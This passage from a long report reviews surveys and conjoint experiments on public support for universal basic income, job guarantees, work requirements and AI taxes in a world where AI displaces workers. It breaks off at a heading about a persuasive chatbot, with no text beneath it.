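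A strict meritocrat might tax the lucky owner but refuse to give the money to an idle neighbour, since neither has earned it. Displaced workers are closer to the losing worker in the experiment, because they were willing to work and lost their jobs to machines. Presenting payments as compensation to these workers would draw on the attitude the experiment measured, unlike lifelong payments to people who had never sought a job. But the compensation argument would apply to fewer people after a generation of AGI, when many adults would never have had a job to lose.

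### Work as a duty

Survey questions come closer to measuring how people feel about a neighbour who doesn't work. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries whether they agree that work is a duty towards society and that people who don't work turn lazy. Its partner, the European Values Study, also asks whether it is humiliating to receive money without having to work for it.

Each item concerns a different belief. People who call work a duty are expressing a belief in reciprocity. Those who say that people without work turn lazy are making a claim about the effects of idleness, much like the widow's fear in the *Guoyu*, rather than about what people without work are owed. The item on humiliation is about how receiving money would feel, and someone can find it humiliating to take a payment and still want a neighbour to have it.

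Agreement rates are risky to compare across countries because people in some countries may be readier to give the approved answer. In the student experiment, only 4.7% of the Chinese students said they had gone against the researchers' expectations at all, compared with about 15% of the French students. If Chinese respondents are similarly agreeable in values surveys, a high rate of agreement that work is a duty will partly reflect politeness. To avoid this problem, Van Hoorn and Maseland measured how much unemployment hurts people.

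People's behaviour in experimental games helps predict their political views. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) compared the two in the United States and five European countries. People who acted as egalitarians, meritocrats or libertarians in the games differed widely in their support for tax and transfer policies. Believing that success comes from merit strongly predicted the policy views of meritocrats, but much less strongly those of other people. *Market luck* (Yusof and Sartor, 2025) also found that choices in an experiment across three countries predicted support for real policies.

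Harrs and Sterba's result suggests why a single survey question about values predicts so little by itself. A belief about how the rich succeed matters mainly to people who think success should be earned. Similarly, agreeing that work is a duty should turn people against a payment only if they also believe the recipients are avoiding that duty. People who agree that work is a duty while jobs are plentiful might support payments to workers replaced by machines but oppose the same payments to anyone who had turned down a job.

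## How many people back a basic income, guaranteed jobs or work requirements?

In August 2025, 23% of American adults favoured a universal basic income, according to a poll by AP-NORC (2025), a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Less than four months earlier, 62% of likely voters had backed an income for every American, funded by big technology companies, according to *Toplines* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The pollsters described very different schemes, which probably explains the 39-point gap better than a change of opinion over one summer.

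Other American polls fall in between. In 2017 Pew Research Center asked about a guaranteed income in a world where machines do many human jobs, and Gallup and Northeastern University asked about one for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Pew Research Center (2020) then asked about a flat $1,000 a month. By 2026 pollsters were also asking about jobs, as in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) by Blue Rose Research, which works for Democrats, and Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026). The progressive pollster Data for Progress asked about both income and jobs in July 2026. Outside the United States, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a dialogue that it and the Windfall Trust, both nonprofits, held with people in 64 countries.

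| Poll | Date and sample | What people were judging | Result (net support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | May 2017, 4,135 US adults | Guaranteed income for all citizens "to meet basic needs" if machines can do many human jobs | 60% in favour |
| Gallup | Sept–Oct 2017, 3,297 US adults | UBI as a minimum income for workers who lose their jobs to AI | 48% v 52% (−4) |
| Pew Research Center | July–Aug 2020, 5,501 US adults | About $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, "whether or not they work" | 45% v 54% (−9) |
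| Rasmussen Reports | Apr–May 2025, 1,067 likely US voters | If AI ends millions of jobs, a tax on big tech to give every American enough for basic necessities | 62% v 22% (+40) |
| AP-NORC | Aug 2025, 1,121 US adults | UBI, a regular cash payment "without work requirements or other conditions" | 23% v 46% (−23) |
| AP-NORC | Same survey | A rule that Medicaid recipients of working age must show that they have a job or are seeking one | 55% v 18% (+37) |
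| Verasight | March 2026, 1,000 US adults | A federal job for any American who wants one, funded by a 5% tax rise on incomes over $200,000 | 65% v 23% (+42) |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026, 6,594 Americans | Which the government should prioritise after AI job losses: "good-paying jobs" or "direct income support" | Jobs 54%, income 17%, neither 15% |
| Data for Progress | July 2026, US voters | A tax on AI companies to fund various programmes | 74% for job creation, 59% for UBI |
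| Collective Intelligence Project | 2026, 1,041 people in 64 countries | A society of guaranteed jobs or one of guaranteed income | Jobs 52%, income 39% |

### Why one basic income polls at 23% and another at 62%

AP-NORC named universal basic income and said it came without conditions, but did not mention AI or where the money would come from. Rasmussen Reports did not use the name or mention work. It began its question by telling voters that many economists expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs, and it proposed that big technology companies provide the money. This is close to giving people an argument in favour and none against.

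AP-NORC also let people say they neither favoured nor opposed the idea, and 29% chose that answer. This option does not explain the gap between the polls, because among people who took a side, support was 33% in the AP-NORC poll and 74% in the Rasmussen Reports survey.

The pollsters' politics do not explain the difference either, because the sponsor of the more favourable poll dislikes basic income. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Heartland Institute's Jack McPherrin called it "a stunning development" that 60% of self-described conservatives were in favour. He and a colleague, Donald Kendal, then argued against basic income in The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming*. They objected that it cuts the link between effort and reward, and that work provides structure, purpose and dignity that "no government check can replicate". Yet they viewed Alaska's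 yearly payment to residents, which comes from a public fund built on oil revenue, more favourably. Alaskans who do not work receive that payment too, so McPherrin and Kendal seem to mind unearned income less when it is small and comes from a common resource.

The conservative majority is more surprising given the party split in 2020. *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* (Gilberstadt, 2020) reported that 78% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents opposed a UBI of $1,000 a month (62% strongly), while 66% of Democrats and Democratic leaners favoured it. UBI had just been the centrepiece of Andrew Yang's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. A question that leaves out the name and proposes taxing Big Tech gives conservatives less reason to answer along party lines. This can only partly explain the difference, since conservatives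 and Republicans are not the same group and the surveys were five years apart.

Income also divided Republicans. In 2020, 43% of those in lower-income households favoured the payment, compared with 17% in middle-income households and 8% in upper-income ones. If AGI reduced the incomes of many middle-income Republicans, some of the opposition could fade even if their principles stayed the same, but people do not always change their politics when they lose money.

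### Does it help to mention AI?

Pew Research Center found 60% support for a guaranteed income in 2017, when it asked people to suppose that robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 45% in 2020, when it did not. That premise may not account for the whole difference, because in 2020 Pew also named a sum of money and told people that the payment would go to adults "whether or not they work". Either detail could have lowered support.

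Gallup also asked about AI, a few months after the 2017 survey, and found only 48% support. Its scheme was for people AI had displaced. Its general description of UBI also limited payments to adults below an income threshold, which is closer to a negative income tax than to a UBI. On paper, this scheme should have been easier to support, because it left out the rich and people with secure jobs.

The largest set of American results also gives little support to the idea that mentioning AI makes a policy more popular. For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a policy group that wants the gains from AI to reach all Americans, had Blue Rose test 79 economic policies. Of these, 61 had more supporters than opponents. Of the 48 policies that directly mentioned AI, 31 had majority support, which implies that 30 of the other 31 did too. The comparison is uneven, because CSAIP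 included the general policies as familiar reference points, while the AI policies contained more novel ideas. Still, worry about AI is evidently not enough to make an unfamiliar tax on it popular.

Respondents in the CSAIP survey read very short arguments for and against each policy before answering. They could not answer "undecided", so a net score of +40 means 70% for and 30% against, and +15 means 57.5% to 42.5%. A dozen policies scored at least +40, and 48 scored at least +15. Policies on jobs and training scored much higher than those on taxation, income support or ownership. CSAIP warns that some policies large enough for the problem face "an uphill battle" with the public. The single sentence of opposition that respondents read is far milder than a campaign, so even a policy that did well in the survey could lose support once opponents spent money against it.

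### Other people's money

Support for a basic income shrinks when supporters have to pay for it themselves. In the 2017 Gallup survey, 48% of adults backed the scheme, and 46% of those supporters, or 22% of all adults, said they would pay higher personal taxes to fund it. Eight in ten supporters wanted the companies that benefit most from AI to pay more tax.

Graduates were less likely than other Americans to support the scheme (42% against 51%), but graduates who supported it were more willing than other supporters to pay more tax for it (64% against 38%). About 27% of graduates therefore both supported the scheme and would pay more tax for it, compared with 19% of people without a degree. The people who would gain most from a payment may also be the least able to afford a higher tax.

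Polls about jobs also show a preference for taxes that respondents are unlikely to pay themselves. Verasight found 65% support for guaranteed jobs funded from incomes over $200,000, and 75% in a parallel group told that the money would come from incomes over $1 million. When Blue Rose Research asked who should fund a programme to protect workers from AI job losses, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. Only 27% chose a tax on people with more than $50 million in assets, although few respondents are likely to own that much. Voters seem to care whether the payer is connected to the harm, as well as whether they would have to pay themselves.

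For an ordinary UBI, "someone else will pay" is mostly wishful, because a payment to everyone costs more than a narrow tax can raise. That would be closer to the truth after AGI. In the opening section's example, the owners of capital receive 160 out of 200, so most of the money would have to come from them. But many voters own a little capital themselves. In December 2025, 38% of Americans told Blue Rose Research that they had investment accounts or a 401(k), a workplace retirement account. A tax on AI profits would reduce the value of some of those savings, and the pollsters didn't mention this in any of these polls.

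### Jobs against cash

Americans prefer jobs to direct payments when they have to choose. In the Blue Rose Research survey of March 2026, three times as many people wanted the government to prioritize new jobs as wanted it to give people money. Trump voters chose jobs by 51% to 13% and Harris voters by 57% to 21%. The two groups differed more on whether the government should intervene at all, with 22% of Trump voters and 8% of Harris voters saying it should not.

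However, the choice was unequal because the jobs were "good-paying", while the money would only let people "meet their basic needs". Most people would take a good salary over a subsistence payment even if they had no view about the dignity of work.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, accuses Blue Rose of presenting its results selectively in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It also objects to an advertisement Blue Rose tested, which said AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. The criticism of the advertisement is fair, but it does not apply to the question about jobs and cash. The advertisement also shows what a firm advising Democrats thinks will win votes. It guaranteed a new job to anyone who lost one to AI, and it protected people's homes "as long as you're willing to work".

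Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a larger Blue Rose poll, from late 2025, that comes closer to the situation after AGI. It asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. More of them wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the machines than any other arrangement, and still more wanted the public to share AI companies' profits. Trump voters were somewhat more likely to favour private ownership, but more of them still favoured broad sharing. Fewer than 30% of respondents thought it would be good to be able to pursue their own interests, even among younger people and non-voters, who were keenest on the idea. Most respondents thought that jobs provide dignity and purpose, and they preferred a job guarantee to a UBI.

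People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards UBI, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs. Middle-aged people were more evenly divided than younger or older people. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, guesses that middle-aged people are less attached to jobs because more of them have one. He concludes that policymakers should work out what a practical job guarantee would look like.

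Pew Research Center's 2017 survey asked about a federal service programme that would pay people for tasks that machines could do faster and more cheaply, and 58% supported it. The question stated the machines' advantage directly, which respondents might otherwise have overlooked when imagining guaranteed jobs. Most Americans therefore accepted the seemingly pointless work that the opening section treated as the weak spot of a job guarantee. They may have thought that the worker would benefit anyway, or that the tasks would still help someone.

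That 58% was almost the same as the 60% who supported a guaranteed income in the same survey. People who rank jobs above cash do not necessarily reject cash. In the Data for Progress poll, 74% of voters backed an AI tax to fund job creation and 59% backed one to fund a UBI, so at least 33% must have supported both. A question that makes people choose between the two does not show this overlap. A government that offered jobs first, and cash to people it could not place, might keep the support of most of these voters.

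The word "dividend" may also help. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults pick one or more of seven ideas in June. A tax on AI companies and data centres, paid out to all Americans as an "AI dividend", was the most popular, at 39.9%. Free retraining got 37.3%, within the margin of error of the dividend, and easier access to unemployment benefits got 36.3%. Unconditional cash did as well as retraining in this survey but was far less popular than jobs in the Blue Rose survey. Verasight's list had no job guarantee, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the word "dividend" and how much from the missing option.

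### Requirements to work

More than half the adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted to make working-age people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, prove that they were working or looking for work. Supporters of this requirement outnumbered opponents by three to one. In the same survey, twice as many adults opposed a UBI as supported it.

These respondents were generally willing to help the poor. In the same survey, 54% said the government spends too little on people in need and 22% said too much. They favoured, by 54% to 13%, extending the child tax credit to families with very low incomes. When asked which was more important, 54% chose making sure that everyone who qualifies for help gets it, and 43% chose making sure that nobody abuses it. But 62% called personal choices a major cause of people remaining in poverty, and only 19% said the same of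 bad luck. People who think that way will want to help children without conditions but ask for something in return from adults who could work.

This result reflects the reciprocity belief and helps explain the 23% support for UBI. How strong that belief would be after AGI is uncertain. Looking for work satisfied the Medicaid rule in the question, so a person could comply for years without finding a job. Mass displacement would also make bad luck a far more obvious explanation for poverty than personal choice. In addition, 27% of respondents had no opinion either way on the rule, and the question left out the fact that people who do work can lose their insurance by failing to complete the paperwork.

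### A dialogue in 64 countries

The preference for jobs extends well beyond the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust asked people to choose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In the Guaranteed Jobs Society, people would work shorter hours in better conditions. In the Guaranteed Income Society, work would no longer be central. The jobs society was preferred by 52% of respondents and the income society by 39%, while 9% had no preference (Perrigo, 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*). As in the Blue Rose survey, the jobs on offer were better than most existing ones.

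Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. In North America they led by only 47.2% to 40.8%, which the organisers call essentially even. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, except those who disliked their current job, who split about equally. People in richer regions were more interested in working less, while people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would rather earn more. A shorter working week would therefore probably appeal most where people can already afford it.

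Participants then explained their choices and voted on one another's explanations. Those who chose jobs wrote mainly about identity, purpose and the company of others, and around 60% of participants agreed with the examples the organisers highlight. Those who chose income wrote about freedom to do meaningful things without having to work to survive, and 62% agreed with them. Many participants must have agreed with both. An even larger share, 72%, agreed with an undecided participant who described the conflict between financial security and the need to contribute.

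Participants broadly agreed that work benefits the worker, but their moral disapproval of people who do not work varied widely between groups. In Indonesia, 75% of participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed "laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 10% of Buddhist participants. A plan that supplied company and purpose might satisfy many people who now choose jobs, but it would not win over those who think free money corrupts.

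Few participants were defending their own jobs. About two-thirds said their job made a meaningful contribution, but only 26.6% said it was a good job by their own definition. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, whom Perrigo interviewed, interpreted their choice as a sign that people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to provide a stable income.

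### Cash, services and a global fund

Distrust could explain why participants in the dialogue gave seemingly conflicting answers about cash. When the organisers asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services such as health care, education, transport and housing, while direct cash came last with 10%. But when the organisers asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

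The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. It cites the 56% of participants who distrusted their government to do what is right, compared with 27% who trusted it. Corruption was the most common worry about an AI wealth fund, which 48.7% mentioned, followed by government interference at 32.2%.

Part of the reversal may have a simpler explanation. One question asked what result people want for their neighbourhood, and the other asked how money from a distant fund should reach people. Cash payments are an obvious way to send money across borders without going through officials. Someone could want a good local hospital, expect their own country to run it, and still want the global fund to pay people directly. Either way, a poll that asked only one of the questions would have found an overwhelming preference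 for or against cash, depending on which one it asked.

Even the two-thirds who wanted cash were not necessarily asking for a UBI. Participants wanted the fund to concentrate on need:

- If the budget was limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need.
- 64% would begin with the poorest regions, even where AI had not caused the poverty.
- 65% would launch where need was greatest, even if that made distribution slower.

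A universal payment gives the same to everyone, which is the opposite of the first of these. The answers fit the Confucian order of priority, or Marx's fund for people unable to work, better than they fit Paine.

While the fund was small, 52% of participants wanted a small team of experts to run it, but 69% wanted a large representative council once it operated worldwide. More participants wanted council members chosen for expertise (48%) than elected (34%) or appointed by governments (11%). The low support for government appointment may be a reasonable response to corrupt governments, but it would be hard to reconcile with the powers such a fund needs, since only governments can levy the taxes that fill it.

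The organisers also asked why AI's benefits should be shared. The most popular reason, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% saw it as payment for the personal data that companies used to train AI. Shared knowledge was the top reason in every income group, but compensation led by 41% to 39% in Europe. Compensation reached 50% in the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment has long been very high.

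The Collective Intelligence Project argues that justifying payments as compensation leads to temporary, conditional help for people who can show harm, while justifying them by shared knowledge gives everyone a continuing claim. The argument from shared knowledge is a modern version of Paine's. It also answers AI companies that say they made their product, because it treats part of what they used as common property. Unlike a claim to compensation for a lost job, it would not run out after a generation. However, 46% is short of a majority, and respondents chose from a list of reasons. Those who thought AI companies owed nothing to anyone may have had few suitable options.

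All of these figures come from people recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds of participants were under 35, and they tended to be urban and heavy users of technology, with 98% encountering AI at least weekly. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the exercise a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. It is unclear whether the sample overstates or understates the preference for jobs over cash. Gilberstadt reported that in 2020 Americans under 30 favoured a UBI by 67% to 33%, while those 65 or older opposed it by 72% to 26%, so an older sample might have chosen jobs by a wider margin. But in the later Blue Rose poll, younger Americans were among those who preferred guaranteed jobs.

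### Basic income in Europe

European polls vary as much as American ones. HotAir's *Universal Basic Income has majority support in the UK and Canada* (2019), a post on a conservative American blog, reports a Gallup survey in which about three-quarters of people in Britain and Canada favoured a UBI to support workers displaced by AI, while a slight majority of Americans opposed it.

The European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across the continent, had already asked about basic income in 2016 and 2017 and found only about half of British people in favour. Its question was much more demanding. Respondents were told that the government would use taxes to pay everyone a monthly income covering essential living costs, whether or not they worked, and that this would replace many other social benefits. Support ranged from roughly a third in Norway to about 80% in Lithuania.

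Norway has the lowest support for a basic income in that range, even though Norwegian bystanders were the most willing in the world to share out a lottery winner's bonus. Norwegians have more to lose than Lithuanians from a scheme that replaces existing benefits, because Norway's benefits are more generous. Low support in northern Europe may therefore reflect satisfaction with the present system as much as any belief about work. That satisfaction could fall quickly if wages no longer funded the system.

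### Wanting the money and backing the policy

In a survey for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in the Chinese city of Tianjin, some 96% of respondents were willing to receive a basic income, and about 83% said it would not change their work. The 96% figure does not measure support for the policy, because people may be willing to take the money without accepting that someone must pay for it and that everyone else will get it too.

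The second of these is often harder to accept. In interviews, Chinese people have said they would take the payment themselves but doubted it was a good idea for others. One participant in the global dialogue expected most recipients to become "addicted to games or similar activities", and added, "That's human nature, and I'm rather pessimistic." Among participants aged 56 to 65, 79% agreed.

The Tianjin answers suggest that such doubts are exaggerated, because if 83% of people would carry on working as before, the typical neighbour would not stop. But people may overestimate their own willingness to keep working, and the remaining 17% is large enough to cause resentment. Someone could also truthfully say that a small payment would not change their work, yet quit if the payment were larger.

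The survey comparing China, Germany and the United States found Chinese support for government redistribution about as high as Germany's, despite Chinese doubts about how other people would use free money. China's constitution also makes work a right as well as a duty, so citizens who lost their jobs to AI could cite it when asking the state for employment. Jobs would be easier than cash to request from officials who warn against "welfarism", at least while the officials could still find useful work for people.

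## Which features of a scheme change people's minds?

People who tell a pollster they oppose a universal basic income may object to paying people who won't work, to paying the rich, to the cost, or to losing the benefits they already have. A single question cannot separate these objections. American support was 23% in one 2025 poll and 62% in another, and nobody can say which detail of the questions caused the gap. Political scientists have tried to find out by randomly varying those details.

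### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two invented schemes side by side, chooses one and usually rates both. A computer picks the features of each scheme at random. For example, one scheme might pay every resident without conditions and be funded by an inheritance tax, while the other pays poor households that must look for work and is funded by defence cuts. A person who chooses the second might have done so for any of its features. But over thousands of pairs, schemes with and without a work condition are alike on average in everything else, so a difference between their ratings must come from the condition.

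*What's not to like?* (Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo, 2021) used this method in Finland in March 2019, showing 1,000 people four pairs of schemes each. The schemes varied in who got the money, whether recipients had to be citizens, what they had to do in return, whether the money went to individuals or households, how much it was and who paid. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each scheme, and the researchers averaged the ratings of all schemes that shared a feature. Finns were well placed to answer because their government had just finished a two-year trial of basic income for unemployed people and no single party was identified with the idea.

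| Feature of the scheme | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 4.49 |
| Recipients must look for work or be unable to work | 4.66 |
| Recipients must do training, education or community work | 4.17 |
| Only people in need receive it | 4.39 |
| Higher income tax on the highest incomes pays for it | 4.96 |
| Only people in need receive it, and they must look for work or be unable to | 5.02 |
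| Only people in need receive it, and the highest incomes pay | 5.27 |

Work requirements had only a small effect on how Finns rated a scheme. Requiring recipients to look for work, or to show that they couldn't, raised its rating by 0.17 points compared with no requirement. Requiring training or community work, the kind of condition a participation income sets, lowered it by 0.32 points, even though such a condition satisfies the reciprocity belief in principle. Rincón and colleagues conclude that a UBI would probably be more popular than a participation income. They didn't test caring for relatives, which Atkinson counted as a contribution and which voters might value more than a training course.

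The score for "no conditions" is also an imperfect measure of opinion on UBI, because the label covered two rules. One imposed no requirements on anyone, and the other paid unemployed people without requiring them to look for a job. The second may have lowered the average because it applies specifically to the group that voters most suspect of idleness.

Support did not clearly depend on who received the money, by itself, or on whether it went to individuals or households. Finns rated a payment above living costs about as highly as one that only covered them, and gave a lower rating only to a token €200.

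How the scheme was funded mattered more. Taxing the highest incomes was the most popular feature in the experiment, while cutting universal services such as health and education to pay for the scheme was especially unpopular. Americans seem to think similarly. *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which they backed redistribution only if a small wealthy minority paid or the costs were hidden.

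In the Finnish study, people's views on who should pay also depended on who would receive the money. They rated payments to the needy much higher if the rich paid, which the researchers call a "Robin Hood" effect. For payments to everyone, they preferred a tax rise on everyone, as if all who receive a benefit should help fund it. That preference would be hard to satisfy after AGI, when most people would have little income to tax. Taxes on companies and capital also raised support for universal payments, and such taxes would still bring in money.

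### Where coverage matters more

A second study of Finland, *Citizens' Opinions About Basic Income Proposals Compared* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont, 2019), reached different conclusions about the size of the payment and foreigners' eligibility. It used conjoint experiments in Finland and Switzerland, where voters had rejected a basic income in 2016. Finns were more favourable than the Swiss, but people in both countries preferred more generous schemes and wanted to restrict non-nationals' access.

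The disagreement about the amount may be smaller than it looks, because a dislike of very small payments would show up in both studies. As for foreigners, Rincón and colleagues compared a citizenship rule with residence rules of up to five years. A five-year rule already excludes newcomers, so respondents may have seen little difference between it and a citizenship rule. Either way, a payment to citizens as owners of common assets would start out more popular than one that new arrivals could claim, at least in these two countries.

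Averages can also hide opposite preferences. *Basic Income in Belgium survey* (Laenen, Mulayi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 3,000 people in spring 2021 that randomly varied a basic income's amount, universality and consequences. The wider BABEL project found that people with low incomes and less education tended to favour generous versions, while richer and better-educated people were less likely to. If Finns divided in the same way, the two groups' preferences would cancel out and the amount would seem not to matter. *The multidimensionality of public support for basic income* (Laenen, Van Hootegem and Rossetti), which reports an earlier Belgian experiment, also found that some types of basic income were more popular than others, so a single figure for support means little.

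*A Robin Hood for all*, by Rincón, found that universality was the most controversial part of a basic income in Spain, whereas in Finland it was the lack of conditions. The two experiments used the same design in the same month. Finland already pays many benefits to everyone who qualifies, whatever their work history. Spain gave generous insurance to people in secure jobs and, until 2020, left minimum incomes to the regions. People may find universal payments stranger where they have seen fewer of them. If so, existing programmes would partly explain the opposition.

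Gielens, Roosma and Achterberg found in *Dimensions of controversy* that people in the Netherlands hold separate but related opinions on universality, redistribution and the absence of conditions. A politician who answers an objection to one may therefore not change people's minds about the other two.

### Supporters who would rather have something else

Left-wing and poorer people usually support UBI more than others do in polls. In *Who's in for no strings*, Rincón García used the Spanish experiment to test whether they also prefer it to the alternatives. After she removed people who had rushed or contradicted themselves, 748 respondents remained. Low-income and left-wing respondents both rated means-tested schemes above universal ones.

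This result counts only partly against UBI, because the preference was for a means test, not for work requirements. Low-income Spaniards rated schemes with and without conditions about equally, and unemployed people had no clear preference on either means-testing or conditions. When Rincón García compared whole packages, left-wing respondents rated a means-tested payment with conditions slightly above a universal, unconditional one, but the gap was too small to rule out chance.

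| Respondents' politics | All schemes | Universal schemes | Universal schemes funded by cutting universal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.58 | 4.41 | 3.64 |
| Centre | 4.13 | 4.03 | 3.68 |
| Right | 4.39 | 3.88 | 5.00 |

Funding affected these ratings far more than work conditions affected the Finnish ones. Right-wing Spaniards rated a universal payment 1.12 points higher if it replaced universal welfare, while left-wing Spaniards rated it 0.77 points lower. Raising taxes on high incomes or capital removed the left's clear preference for a means-tested payment over a universal one, but did not reverse it. UBI has attracted both socialists and admirers of small government, but the table shows that they would struggle to pass a law together because each side dislikes the funding that appeals to the other.

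### Who deserves help

People seem to judge a scheme's recipients as well as the scheme itself. In 2000 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed that they judge recipients by five criteria of deservingness. *Deserving Hukou* (Østerby-Jørgensen, 2022) describes these criteria, and the table below applies them to two people whom AGI might leave without a wage.

| Criterion | Who deserves more | Worker replaced by AI | Adult whom no firm has ever hired |
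|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People not to blame for their need | Strong claim | Strong if others accept that there were no jobs |
| Attitude | People who are compliant | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |
| Reciprocity | People who have contributed or are likely to | Strong, after years of work | Weak |
| Identity | People who belong to "our community" | Strong for locals | Strong for locals |
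| Need | People in greater need | Depends on savings | Usually strong |

A UBI ignores all five, though limiting it to citizens would take account of identity. The Finnish ratings suggest that need alone does not persuade many people. Schemes reserved for the needy scored 4.39, and requiring recipients to look for work or be unable to work raised the score to 5.02. Rincón and colleagues infer that Finns did not think the needy deserving enough without that requirement.

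Østerby-Jørgensen studied how Chinese people use the criteria. Between 2019 and 2021, he and his assistants interviewed 66 people working in Beijing about migrants from elsewhere in China. Under the *hukou* system, each citizen inherits a registered home and can claim public welfare only there. A cleaner from another province can work in Beijing for decades without qualifying for the city's social assistance.

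The interviewees relied almost entirely on identity and reciprocity, but they disagreed about what those meant. Some treated all Chinese people as one community and so considered migrants deserving. Others defined belonging by family and home town, so they thought migrants had a claim elsewhere. Some thought any contribution counted, while others expected the particular abilities a city like Beijing needs.

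Interviewees may have rarely mentioned blame or need partly because of the topic. Migrants have jobs, so people had little reason to ask whether they were idle or destitute. The sample also included only people in Beijing. Even so, the disagreement over reciprocity matters for income without work. Østerby-Jørgensen draws on research that distinguishes between paying money into the system, doing a job society needs, and behaving well. Without paid work, most people could no longer do the first two. A government that still wanted something in return might require good behaviour, which officials can define as they like.

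### Does it matter that a machine took the job?

The control criterion implies that people would be more generous to workers displaced by AI than to other unemployed people, since displaced workers can't be blamed for losing their jobs to a better machine. The polls in the previous section gave this idea mixed support.

Experiments have given little reason to hope that informing people about the threat of automation will change their views on policy. In three experiments with American workers, published as "No Rage Against the Machines" (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told some participants how automation was affecting employment. They came to see it as a bigger threat to American jobs, but their views on welfare policy did not change. Zhang gathered her data before ChatGPT appeared, so her respondents were imagining a distant problem. She also did not test the control criterion's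 prediction that people judge a particular displaced worker more kindly.

The largest recent experiment concerns rules for AI instead of payments. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) analysed a survey, begun in 2024, of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, Germany and South Korea. Respondents considered scenarios for how AI would affect jobs and said how strictly governments should regulate it at work. They wanted the strictest rules when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenarios changed views across the political spectrum, including among voters for the radical right.

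People did not want the strictest rules when job losses raised profits, as they should have if they mainly resented owners getting rich at workers' expense. They seem instead to have cared whether the losses produced any benefit. Voters may therefore tolerate displacement that produces wealth, which would help somewhat if a government wants to let AI replace workers and tax the proceeds. But a promise of new jobs reassured people more than anything else, and after AGI that promise would be false.

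Whether people expect AI to affect them personally may matter more than what they know about it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment on AI rules with 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. People who expected AI to affect them personally prioritized safety over innovation more than others did. Left-right ideology made no difference. People's views on AI policy could shift quickly once their own jobs are at stake, but no experiment covered here shows that their views on unconditional payments would also shift.

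### Messages about equality, family and freedom

Campaigners can describe a scheme differently without changing it. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *American Politics Research* by Changlip Kim, Soren Jordan and colleagues, which tested whether descriptions that appeal to a person's values can win support. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in May 2022 and kept the 2,024 who answered every question about their values. They measured how strongly each person believed in reducing inequality and in preserving traditional families.

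Each person then read an unrelated story about baseball or one of four short articles about basic income, which the researchers adapted from news coverage of pandemic stimulus payments:

- An equality message in favour said that UBI would give everyone an "equal shot".
- An equality message against said that it would split society into "those who work and those who don't".
- A family message in favour said that it would help households return to living on one income.
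- A family message against said that it would pay for drug-taking and undermine families.

*Basic Income Is More Than a Left-versus-Right Debate* (Mureithi, 2026) found that the first message raised support among people who valued equality, whether they were Democrats, independents or Republicans. The family message in favour did not reliably persuade traditionalists. The Republican result for the first message rests on only 10 people, so one person moving from 1 to 7 on the seven-point scale would raise the average by 0.6 points. The study shows more convincingly that an argument works on people who already share its premise, and few Republicans shared the premise of the first message.

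Earlier attempts to persuade conservatives had conflicting results. Dolan cites a 2022 experiment in which telling them that UBI would shrink the bureaucracy and encourage personal responsibility did not soften their opposition. *Narratives of freedom reduce conservative opposition to a universal basic income policy* reports three online experiments with 1,895 American adults, in which describing the policy's features was not enough to win support from both sides, but a story about individual freedom did reduce conservative opposition. Freedom may appeal to a moral belief in a way that administrative savings do not. The participants in the three experiments were volunteers, not a representative sample.

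These effects also occur outside American party politics. In Taiwan, where parties have not yet taken sides on UBI, Yen and Liu (2026) found in *Cultural theory and policy framing in attitudes toward universal basic income* that the same framing could raise support in some groups and have no effect, or the opposite effect, in others, depending on their wider outlook on authority and society. A South Korean experiment, *Work disincentive perceptions and welfare state attitudes*, tested the warning that benefits discourage work. The same warning had different effects on support for means-tested and universal payments, and on richer and poorer respondents. The idleness argument may therefore not work equally well against every design.

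### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

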